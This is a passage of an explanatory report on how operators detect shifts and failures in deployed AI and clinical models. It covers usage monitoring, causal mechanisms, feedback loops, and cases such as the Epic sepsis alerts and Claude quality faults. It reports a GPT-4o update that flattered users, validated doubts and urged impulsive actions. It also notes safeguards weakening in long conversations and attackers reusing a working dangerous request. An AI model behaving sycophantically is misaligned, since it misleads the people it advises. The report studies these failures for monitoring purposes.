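An operator needs to know which group each request comes from, but that information is often missing. Seegmiller and Preum had no user accounts, so they treated each anonymized internet address as one person. OpenAI relies on the ages people report. According to the guide to its public usage data, it infers gender from first names, using only names for which more than 95% of people share a gender.

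Grouping users by behavior, such as language, topic, conversation length or time since sign-up, requires less information about identity, but these groups can still be sensitive. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 47% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice and 27% for mental health support, despite clear reservations about privacy. Whether they considered a use of their chats appropriate depended mainly on conditions such as consent and anonymity.

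Chatterji and colleagues describe a way to measure use without anyone reading the messages:

1. Software draws a random sample of messages and removes personal details.
2. A language model assigns each message to categories, such as work or non-work, using up to ten earlier messages as context.
3. Researchers see only the categories.

To check the categories, the researchers compared the model's labels with people's labels on public WildChat conversations. They also linked some users to data on jobs and education in a "clean room", a system that let them run approved calculations without seeing individual records and released results only for groups of at least 100 users.

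OpenAI also protects its public figures with differential privacy. Before publication, software adds enough random noise to the counts to make it hard to learn anything about a particular message. The noise matters little for large groups but can hide a change in a small one. The 100-user threshold also conceals a new group while it is still small, when a warning would be most useful.

Researchers can also study conversations that users have agreed to share. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws 37,845 conversations from a newer version of WildChat, which records each user's country, the time and a scrambled internet address. But people who share their chats in exchange for free access may differ from a company's usual customers, so the mix of users in this data is a poor substitute for the operator's own records.

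Outsiders also get the information later. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) added the figures for September 2026 on October 26. A company can see the same change in its own records within a day, so much of the time for acting on an early warning has passed before the public gets the data.

### When safety scores stay flat

The mix of users can matter even more for safety, because a small group may face most of the harm. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 1% of conversations about suicide. If such conversations grow from 0.1% to 0.3% of use, three times as many go wrong. The chatbot still scores 99% on a fixed test of such conversations, and the extra failures are only one in 50,000 of all conversations, too few to show in an overall metric.

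According to Platformer, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users (about 1.2 million people) expressed suicidal intent in a given week, 0.15% (also about 1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% (about 560,000) showed signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. One set of estimates can't show whether these shares are rising, but even if they stay the same, the number of potentially vulnerable users grows with the service. At a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people.

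OpenAI also reported that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases in a test of suicidal conversations, up from 77% for the previous version (Dataconomy, 2025). Because the test is fixed, the rise reflects the change to the model and not any change in the users. OpenAI also said it was adding tests for severe mental health problems among ChatGPT users.

**Longer conversations** can make a model less safe even if its users stay the same. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates the safeguards after many messages. In an invented example, a chatbot fails in 1% of short conversations and 5% of long ones. If long conversations grow from 10% to 30% of use, the overall failure rate rises from 1.4% to 2.2%, but a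 test of only short conversations still shows 1%. An operator can track conversation length without knowing who the users are or what they discuss.

General satisfaction may not reveal such problems either. OpenAI tested summaries meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that emerge only over many messages. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. A metric based on those preferences would barely change if this safeguard were lost.

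Automated agents change how much of a model's work a person oversees. Anthropic's June report describes a shift from conversations to long tasks that Claude carries out with less guidance. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds, while the median session that does so in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has one human prompt. Anthropic's March report found that automated trading and related work had at least doubled as a share of the requests that other companies' software sends to Claude. A person can ignore a bad investment tip in a chat, but an automated system may act on it before anyone reads it. The reports show a change in exposure to this kind of risk, but neither measures whether harm rose as a result.

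Agents also make usage harder to count. Claude Code splits one job into many smaller requests, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. Counting requests can therefore make a few people who switch to agents look like a large new group, while counting sessions can make a day of automated work look like one short chat.

**New attackers** are the hardest group to detect from changes in who uses the model. If a model refuses 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a safety test, ordinary misusers might succeed about 1% of the time, but an attacker who finds one of the ten requests that work can succeed every time by reusing it. If that attacker shares the request, harm can grow quickly while the test score stays at 99%.

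By the delay formula from the first section, ln(γ)/D, a change in a small group takes much longer to detect than the same proportional change in a large one. If we allow one false alarm per billion conversations, detecting that a group has doubled from 0.15% to 0.30% of use takes about 36,000 conversations, while detecting a doubling from one conversation in 100,000 to two takes about 5.4 million. In a sample of 100,000 a month, the size OpenAI uses for its public data, the first change would take 11 days to detect and the second more than four years. These figures assume that software identifies every member of the group correctly, which attackers try to prevent by posing as ordinary users.

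Published usage data are even less likely to reveal these groups. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who said they were under 18, accounts that OpenAI had banned, and people who used ChatGPT without logging in. These exclusions protect privacy and make the data more consistent, but they remove many of the children and attackers whose arrival would matter most for safety. An operator can monitor these groups separately, for example by tracking how many accounts it bans each day and what their users were trying to do.

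## Does monitoring causal mechanisms give earlier warning than monitoring inputs?

A causal mechanism is the process that produces one variable from its direct causes, such as the way an infection produces a fever. Monitoring mechanisms gives earlier warning than monitoring inputs only if operators also measure something that is not a model input, such as a laboratory result that arrives before the final diagnosis. Operators who monitor each mechanism separately can often find out which one has changed, which helps them judge whether an alarm matters.

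### One term for each mechanism

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. It lets statisticians write the joint distribution of all the variables as a product with one term per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | its causes) × … × P(Xₙ | its causes)

In the clinic described earlier, flu causes fever, so the product is P(flu) × P(fever | flu). P(fever) × P(flu | fever) gives the same joint distribution but conditions the cause on its effect.

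When an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu from 20% to 50%, only P(flu) changes in the causal version, because flu still causes a fever in 90% of those who have it and 10% of other patients still have one. In the reversed version, both terms change. The share of patients with a fever rises from 26% to 50%, and the share of feverish patients who have flu rises from 69% to 90%.

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that real changes usually alter few causal mechanisms. If it holds, an operator has to repair only part of a causal model after a change, as *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) explains. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) cautions that sparsity is hard to verify, and that every mechanism may seem to shift in a system with many unmeasured causes.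 COVID-19, for example, changed who came to hospital, which tests they had and how doctors treated them, all within weeks.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes by where in the graph they begin. The table adapts its five types.

| Where the change begins | Example | What the inputs show |
|---|---|---|
| A variable with no causes in the graph | More older patients arrive | The change |
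| The mechanism of an input | Doctors order a blood test for milder cases | The change |
| The mechanism of the outcome | Patients become resistant to a drug | Nothing, unless the outcome affects an input |
| A common cause of an input and the outcome | Patients arrive more severely ill | Often a change, but not its effect on the outcome |
| The arrows | A new tax starts to affect demand for a product | Depends on the arrows |

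Drawing a causal graph doesn't help an input monitor detect a change in how the outcome depends on its causes, because testing P(outcome | its causes) requires outcome data.

A causal graph is more useful for judging an alarm that has already sounded. Barboza and colleagues prove that if the mechanism of an input changes and the mechanism of the outcome doesn't, the probability of the outcome given all its direct causes stays the same. For example, if doctors start ordering a blood test for milder cases, a model that uses all the direct causes of the outcome can keep the relation it learned, although it may be less accurate for kinds of patients it has rarely seen.

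### Finding the mechanism that changed

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, give a procedure for tracing a change to its source:

1. Experts draw the graph, often with help from an algorithm that looks for dependencies in the data.
2. Software pools the old and new cases and adds a column that marks the period. For each variable, it tests whether the period still helps to predict the variable once its direct causes are known. If so, the mechanism has changed.
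3. Software ranks the changed mechanisms by their effect on a target, such as the average of one variable.

The ranking is difficult because the effect of one change can depend on the others. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 8% to 16% after a hospital admits more older patients and replaces a blood test. The operator simulates each change separately and finds that the new age mix alone would raise the error rate to 10%, and the new blood test alone to 9%. If the age mix changes first, it adds 2 percentage points and the blood test adds 6. If the blood test changes first, it adds 1 point and the age mix adds 7.

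The usual solution is the Shapley value, which averages each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders. The age mix gets (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5 points and the blood test gets (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5, which add up to the full 8. With many mechanisms, software has to approximate the average, because the number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism.

Budhathoki and colleagues applied their method to US census data from 1994 to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. The main cause was a difference in the mechanism for occupation given education, as men and women with the same level of education held different jobs. The study compared two groups, so it shows how the method assigns causes but not how quickly it would detect a change over time.

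*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) attributes the change in a model's performance to individual shifts, because the size of a shift doesn't show how much harm it does. The researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing some of the older patients from the training data, and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. The Brier score, where higher is worse, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that (29.5%) to age. Adding more older Midwestern patients to the training data shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This helped more than retraining on the few Southern patients, alone or combined with the original data.

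Zhang and colleagues' method needs labels from both environments, so it can explain a decline only after the operator can measure it. Budhathoki and colleagues' method can use any target that the operator records promptly, including the model's own predictions. If the target is the model's predictions, the method can explain why they changed but not show whether they are wrong.

Operators can also include their own software in the graph. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map that covers the data pipeline, the models, the business rules that use their predictions, and the outside world. In one example, one model predicts which customers will leave and another ranks the offers to send them. If the rankings shift, operators might use the map to trace the change to a new policy on whom to contact, which has exposed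 the ranking model to different customers. If nothing inside the company explains a shift, they look for outside causes, which they can see only through the company's records. The result may be "cannot determine". Leest and colleagues illustrate the approach with scenarios but have not yet tested it on a working system.

### An early outcome in the chain

To get a warning before the labels arrive, the operator needs an earlier outcome that the same change affects. In an invented example, a hospital's model uses a feverish patient's temperature, heart rate and blood count to judge whether an infection is bacterial. Doctors review the final diagnosis a month later, but the laboratory reports within two days whether bacteria have grown in a culture of the patient's blood. The kind of infection affects the model's inputs, the culture and the diagnosis.

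Suppose a virus then arrives that produces the same temperatures, heart rates and blood counts as a bacterial infection. The share of feverish patients with a positive culture falls from 30% to 15%. An input monitor detects nothing unusual, and the model recommends antibiotics for many people who don't need them.

Suppose the hospital sees 40 feverish patients a day and accepts one false alarm a year. It needs about 157 culture results to detect the change, according to the delay formula ln(γ)/D with γ = 14,600 and D = 0.061. Collecting that many samples takes about four days and the results take two more, so the alarm comes after roughly six days. If the reviewed diagnoses showed the same fall, the hospital would need as many of them, but each would take 30 days to arrive, so the alarm would come after about 34 days. Monitoring cultures therefore saves 28 days, the difference between the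 two reporting delays.

An early outcome is also most informative when it is close, in the causal graph, to the mechanism that changed. Budhathoki and colleagues write the divergence of the joint distribution as the sum of the divergences of its mechanisms. If only one mechanism has changed, all the evidence is in that term, and variables further along the chain show a weaker change. Suppose 20% of patients with a positive culture need intensive care, compared with 10% of the rest. If the share of positive cultures halves from 30% to 15%, the share of patients who need intensive care falls only from 13% to 11.5%. Detecting that fall would take about 9,300 patients, or 233 days.

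Positive cultures can fall for reasons other than the arrival of a virus. The laboratory may have changed its method, or doctors may have started giving antibiotics before taking the sample, which can stop bacteria from growing. These are separate mechanisms in the graph, so the hospital can check each one. It can send the laboratory samples known to contain bacteria and look at the results of patients who had not taken antibiotics before being sampled.

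Early outcomes exist for other medical models too. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, describes a system in which a language model extracts provisional diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Hospital staff inspect the cases where the two disagree. According to the review, the extracted labels can be wrong, so the operator also has to monitor the labeling system. For a model that predicts returns, the early outcome can be part of the final outcome, as with the first five days of the 20-day stock returns.

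Even a prompt outcome comes after the change has begun to affect patients. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) describes a condition under which a signal can move before predictions get worse. Suppose a classifier can recognize a case from either of two patterns, and the environment gradually erodes one of them. The predictions stay correct while the other pattern survives, but a monitor can already detect that the model relies on different parts of the input. The lead lasts only as long as this transition, so a sudden change that destroys both patterns together gives no early warning.

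### When the model's advice changes the outcome

A model can also change the mechanism that produces the outcome it predicts. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. The doctor sees the prediction and may schedule a follow-up appointment within five days. If the appointment prevents a readmission, the warning that prompted it looks like a false alarm because the patient didn't return.

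Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would be readmitted without a follow-up appointment, and appointments prevent half of those readmissions. The hospital observes 20 readmissions, so the model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, appears to be 20% instead of 40%. Later, the environment changes so that only 25 of every 100 flagged patients would be readmitted without an appointment. If doctors also stop scheduling appointments, all 25 are readmitted, and the measured value rises from 20% to 25% even though the model has become much worse.

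The opposite error is also possible. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns of self-fulfilling prophecies, which are predictions that come true because they change treatment. A model that wrongly predicts death could look accurate because doctors stopped treating the patient.

Feng and colleagues compared three criteria for an alarm. The negative predictive value in the table is the share of unflagged patients who are not readmitted.

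| What the monitor checks | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average positive and negative predictive values | Easy to interpret | Can miss a decline in one group |
| The same values in each group | More sensitive to a decline in a chosen group | Needs more data at the start to set a limit for each group |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Most sensitive | Hard to interpret, and may reveal a flaw that was there from the start |

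They tested each criterion on ordinary hospital records, where doctors decide who gets an appointment, and on data from an experiment that assigns appointments partly at random. To correct for the effect of the model's advice, the monitors of predictive values give more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely. A patient who had a one-in-five chance of receiving the treatment they got counts as five patients. The monitor of extreme predictions doesn't need these weights.

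Feng and colleagues simulated twelve sudden changes in the relation between patients' characteristics and readmission, each starting at the 500th patient. The changes differed in size, in which patients they affected and in whether they applied to those with or without an appointment. Among the monitors that corrected for the model's influence, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was smaller or affected fewer patients.

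A naive monitor that ignored the effect of appointments performed inconsistently. It was the fastest when the change affected everyone, because its measured positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use, but it was among the slowest in other versions. Ordinary records contained more patients without appointments, so random assignment sped up detection of changes affecting patients with appointments but slowed detection of changes affecting those without.

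Feng and colleagues consider the check for extreme predictions on ordinary records a reasonable choice for this case, but it assumes that the records contain every factor that affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) also notes that monitoring only patients who received standard care works best if treatment decisions don't hide the areas where the model has got much worse.

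Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, object that the methods of Feng and colleagues test whether performance has changed without estimating by how much. They add that one of the earlier methods becomes less effective as doctors trust the model more, which is when the distortion is worst. Their own correction estimates what would have happened without the model:

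corrected positive predictive value = observed value + (readmissions prevented per patient / share of patients flagged)

In the example above, suppose the 100 flagged patients are a tenth of all patients. The appointments prevent 20 readmissions per 1,000 patients, or 0.02 per patient, so the corrected value is 20% + 0.02/0.1 = 40%.

In simulations where the model's true performance stayed constant, the observed positive predictive value differed from the true value by about 65% of the true value once the model had raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points. The corrected values stayed close to the true ones. But the correction depends on a separate estimate of how well the treatment works, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether that estimate omits an unmeasured cause.

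A hospital could avoid this problem by withholding the model's advice for some randomly chosen patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating such a model safely requires recent data on patients treated without it. Ansari and colleagues reply that once doctors rely on a tool, withholding it may put patients at risk.

Before release, an experiment can show whether predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning yes-or-no predictions at random and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. By their formula, a difference between outcome rates of 40% and 20% needs at least 40 people in each group, while a difference between 20% and 18% needs about 3,000. With groups of those sizes, the test would still detect the difference only about half the time.

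These corrections make the readmission metric more trustworthy, but they don't shorten the 30-day wait for it. An operator who wants to know sooner still needs an outcome that can be observed earlier.

### Simulating a change before release

A causal graph can also help before there is any change to detect. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, used one to find which changes would break a model. The model used data from a survey on mental health in the technology industry to predict whether a respondent had sought treatment. An algorithm inferred the graph from the data, following a few rules, such as that nothing in the survey causes a person's age. The researchers then fitted an equation to each mechanism, which let them generate artificial respondents and alter one mechanism at a time.

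In one simulated scenario, people whose mental health interfered with their work increasingly treated themselves instead of seeking professional help. The link between interference and treatment weakened by up to 50% over 20 steps. The model's precision (positive predictive value) started at 0.78 and fell below the preset limit of 0.70 when the link was about 35% weaker. That figure is approximate, since repeated simulations put the crossing point anywhere between 21% and 44%.

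None of the monitors that worked without labels gave a reliable alarm. One tracked the largest shift among the 22 inputs and crossed its threshold at 14 of the 21 points checked. These alarms were noise, because the simulation had not changed how it generated any input. Another monitor tracked the inputs' combined pattern and never raised an alarm.

Monitors that used labels detected the fall, but only if the labels came soon enough. With 300 cases a day and immediate labels, an alarm set to fire when precision dropped by more than five percentage points did so after about ten days. With labels a week late, it fired about a week later. With labels a month late, it never fired, because the simulation covered only about 35 days and ended roughly a week before the first alarm would have come.

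The simulated graph shows in advance which link to watch and how much it can weaken before precision falls below the limit, but it can't detect that people have started treating themselves. Lafrance and colleagues weakened the links from the five inputs that a standard method ranked as most important to the predictions. Precision fell below the limit only when they weakened the link from work interference. An operator who knew this could ask a small sample of new respondents whether they had sought treatment, or retrain the model to depend less on that one answer.

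### Where the graph fails

Data alone generally can't determine the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model loses the same amount of accuracy whether X causes Y and X has shifted, or Y causes X and Y has shifted. If the operator draws the arrow the wrong way, the method attributes the loss to two mechanisms when only one has changed. Lafrance and colleagues repeated their simulation with three other graphs, one with a deliberately implausible arrow, and the crossing point stayed between 30% and 40%. So this result depended little on the exact graph, but all four graphs came from the same survey.

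A graph that is right at first can also become wrong. The method in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) allows the mechanisms to change but assumes that the arrows stay the same. A new tax that affects demand would violate that assumption.

Unmeasured causes create a different problem. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give mainly to the most severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If the hospital doesn't record severity and patients start arriving sicker, the relation between treatment and recovery changes in the data even though the treatment works as well as before. No amount of such data can show that the treatment's effect has stayed the same.

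A change in which patients enter the data can make stable mechanisms appear to change. When a neighboring clinic starts sending over its feverish patients, flu still causes fever as often as before. But in the receiving clinic's records, the share of patients with a fever rises from 90% to 96% among those with flu and from 10% to 24% among those without. The share of patients with flu also rises, from 20% to 36%, so every part of the causal model seems to have changed. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is to suspect a hidden influence when the same mechanisms repeatedly seem to change together.

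Testing a mechanism is also harder than testing a single variable, because the test has to compare cases with the same causes. Ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations, so a hospital with 40 patients a day would see each one about once every 26 days on average. Statistical models can pool information across combinations, but errors in the models can then look like changes in the mechanism. Budhathoki and colleagues warn that two samples from the same environment will usually give slightly different estimates of a mechanism, making it look as if the mechanism has changed. Checking first whether the difference is statistically significant reduces this problem, but 20 tests of stable mechanisms at the 5% level still produce one false alarm on average.

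Singh and colleagues avoid relying on the full causal graph because operators rarely know it. Their method looks for groups in which performance has fallen sharply, then tests whether a shift in a small set of variables could explain the fall. It needs labels from the new environment, so it helps with diagnosis more than with early warning.

Causal mechanisms are hardest to monitor for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list them all, let alone test each one. A loan model has one outcome and a fixed list of inputs, so experts can at least debate which variables cause which. A chatbot's input can be any text, and what makes an answer right depends on the question. For example, tax law determines the right answer to a tax question but doesn't affect whether a piece of code runs.

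Operators can still draw a causal graph for one narrow use, which is to work out which changes a check can detect. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers a clinical AI system and a second AI system, the judge, that checks its answers. The clinical system can change through its model, instructions, tools or the record templates it reads. The judge can change through its own model, its scoring rules or new calibration data. A change in the mix of patients affects both. Having the judge rescore a fixed set of cases can reveal a change in the judge but, as with any held-out test, not a change in the patients, so clinicians also have to review fresh cases.

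## When have users and experts noticed a problem before the metrics did?

People who work with a model every day can notice failures that nobody thought to measure. In four well-documented cases, nurses, testers or users objected to an AI system's behavior before the usual metrics showed a serious problem. In three of them, the developer had changed the system. Only the nurses were responding to a change in the environment, and the study of their case didn't measure whether the model had become less accurate.

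Some teams already monitor their models mainly through reports from users and colleagues. In a survey of 91 people who work with machine learning (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*), 47% used automated monitoring, 19% monitored by hand, and 9% relied on user feedback. Leest and colleagues held seven group discussions with practitioners in 2025, and in five of them, teams depended on colleagues' informal judgment to tell whether a model's outputs were right. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner said. Some teams learned of faults through "an angry phone call".

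### Nurses and the sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The university's hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6.

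In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the university paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, said alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable".

The complaints prompted Singh and others to count the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted at most one alert per patient per day in records from four health systems, including Michigan's.

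| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

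Wong and colleagues point out that the share of patients with alerts could have risen without any fault in the model, because hospitals had canceled elective operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of those who remained. But cancellations can't increase the number of alerts, so the extra 410 a day must have come from patients who were new or had become sicker. Many of them may really have been in danger, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

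An earlier letter to a medical journal, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), made the stronger claim that the alerts were "spurious" and that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, because the same fever would now indicate a different risk. Singh co-wrote both publications, but the later one acknowledges that it did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so its figures can't confirm the claim.

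Both explanations could be true. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several health conditions, so a sicker mix of patients could have reduced its accuracy. The model had also been weak before the pandemic. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a study of about 40,000 hospitalizations in 2018 and 2019, in which the model's AUC was 0.63 and only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis. Most of the alerts nurses received were therefore already false alarms, and only the number of them may have changed.

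Pausing the alerts may have been right even if the model was as accurate as before. Wong and colleagues note that accurate alerts can still disrupt an overstretched hospital, and that the hospital's usual response to sepsis may not suit patients with COVID-19.

The nurses' reports came before anyone had measured the model's accuracy, but software that tracked the share of patients with an alert might have been faster, and it would have needed no labels. Across the 24 hospitals, that share was already 11% one week after the first case and 15% a week later. Monitoring the total number of alerts would have revealed the change later, because the total fell slightly in the first week as patients left. Wong and colleagues don't say when the first nurse complained, so the exact lead is unknown.

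The model's second version still produces too many alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays, but a low positive predictive value and a high alert burden.

### Testers and the sycophantic chatbot

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it pleased users at the expense of good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

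OpenAI's fixed tests had "generally looked good" before the release. The company had also run an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, and users given the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk with each new model at length, said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' vague impression against good results, and it released the update based on the good results.

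OpenAI then spent two days watching early use and user feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers gave their warning before the public could complain. It's hard to say how much weight that warning deserved, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. OpenAI has nevertheless changed its rules so that testers' impressions can block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned to have volunteers try some updates and comment on them before everyone gets them.

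User feedback helped cause the problem as well as reveal it. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and OpenAI believes this probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A metric based on those ratings could have improved as the model became more sycophantic. Written complaints are more useful here because they can describe what is wrong with an answer that many people like.

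### Two rounds of complaints about Claude

Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when its Claude models gave worse results. In both periods, users complained before the company's tests reproduced the faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026.

| What changed | Began | Fixed or reversed |
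|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5, 2025 | From September 4 |
| A server setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 |
| A software bug disrupted the choice of the next word | Late August 2025 | September 4 to 12 |
| Claude Code spent less effort on reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 |
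| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions | March 26, 2026 | April 10 |
| A new instruction limited the length of Claude's messages | April 16, 2026 | April 20 |

The first fault of 2025 initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic writes that their reports were "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". The company began investigating in late August, after complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On August 29, a routine change to how it distributed traffic made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints also jumped on August 29, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change.

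Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

In 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic began investigating in early March and again found the first reports hard to tell from normal variation. At first, neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

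Anthropic knew about the effect of one of the three changes in advance. Before lowering the default reasoning effort, it had measured slightly worse performance and accepted it in return for faster answers. Many users disagreed with that choice, so their complaints were more about priorities than an undetected fault. The bug that deleted reasoning is a clearer example of a problem that testing missed. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by staff, because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Weeks of testing the length limit had also shown no harm, but one of the broader tests Anthropic ran during the investigation showed a 3% drop.

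Outsiders had trouble measuring the decline, and figures from two firms don't show how much harm the three changes did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quotes the head of the security firm TrustedSec as saying that his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. TrustedSec tracked defects, security issues and task completion rates, but Nolan doesn't say how the firm combined them into one figure. Veracode found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced security flaws in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1, but this compares two models, not one product before and after the faults.

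### A changed system is not a changed environment

In these company cases, the faults came from changes to the system. A fixed test can in principle detect such changes, but not a regime change. OpenAI and Anthropic missed the faults because their tests covered too little or did not match real use.

These cases show that people can notice failures that metrics miss, but they don't prove that people give advance warning of a regime change. The sepsis case comes closer because the patients had changed. But accuracy wasn't measured, so the case can't show that the nurses complained before it declined.

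The sycophancy case did involve one slower change in the environment. OpenAI writes that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, more than they had even a year earlier. Flattery is more dangerous in answers about a marriage or an illness than in help with a spreadsheet. The company says that fully recognizing this change was one of its biggest lessons, so complaints about a faulty update seem to have drawn its attention to a shift in use.

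### Why people can notice first

Some faults mostly affect a few people. In the 2025 routing fault, once a user's request reached the wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose an assistant normally gets 10% of answers wrong but gets every misrouted request wrong. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall error rate rises only to 10.7%. An operator would need about 49,000 graded answers to detect that rise, by the delay formula ln(γ)/D with one false alarm per million answers. A user who gets only wrong answers would have equally strong evidence after six answers. Real misrouted answers were not all wrong, so both numbers would be higher in practice.

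People also have information about a case that the model lacks, as when a nurse sees the patient as well as the score. Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for disagreement between a model's predictions and their own judgment, and to consider whether their practice has recently changed. Their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* gives the example of troponin, which blood tests measure to detect heart damage. With older tests, a positive result almost always meant a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests are also positive in many other conditions. Doctors who know that the laboratory has switched tests will interpret the result differently, but a model trained on the old results won't.

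The supplement also reports that recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after US health authorities introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis. At the same time, recorded deaths among these patients became less common. A drift detector might detect both changes, but the staff who enter the codes could explain why they happened.

People can learn of outside events before those events show up in a model's data. In discussions with Leest and colleagues, practitioners said that business analysts pick up new trends quickly and warn them of supply-chain disruptions. Public health agencies similarly learn of some outbreaks from alert clinicians, and central banks hear about the economy from business contacts.

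People can also report a failure before anyone has defined a metric for it. OpenAI's testers said that something felt off before the company had a test for the problem. Claude Code's users complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive before engineers found that a bug was deleting its reasoning.

### Why reports can mislead

Complaints arrive even when nothing has changed, and their number varies from day to day. Suppose a service has 50,000 conversations and 50 complaints a day. By chance alone, the daily count will often be seven higher or lower. A fault now affects 0.8% of conversations, and one in a hundred of the people affected complains, which adds four complaints a day. For daily counts that rise from an average of λ₀ to λ₁,

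D = λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

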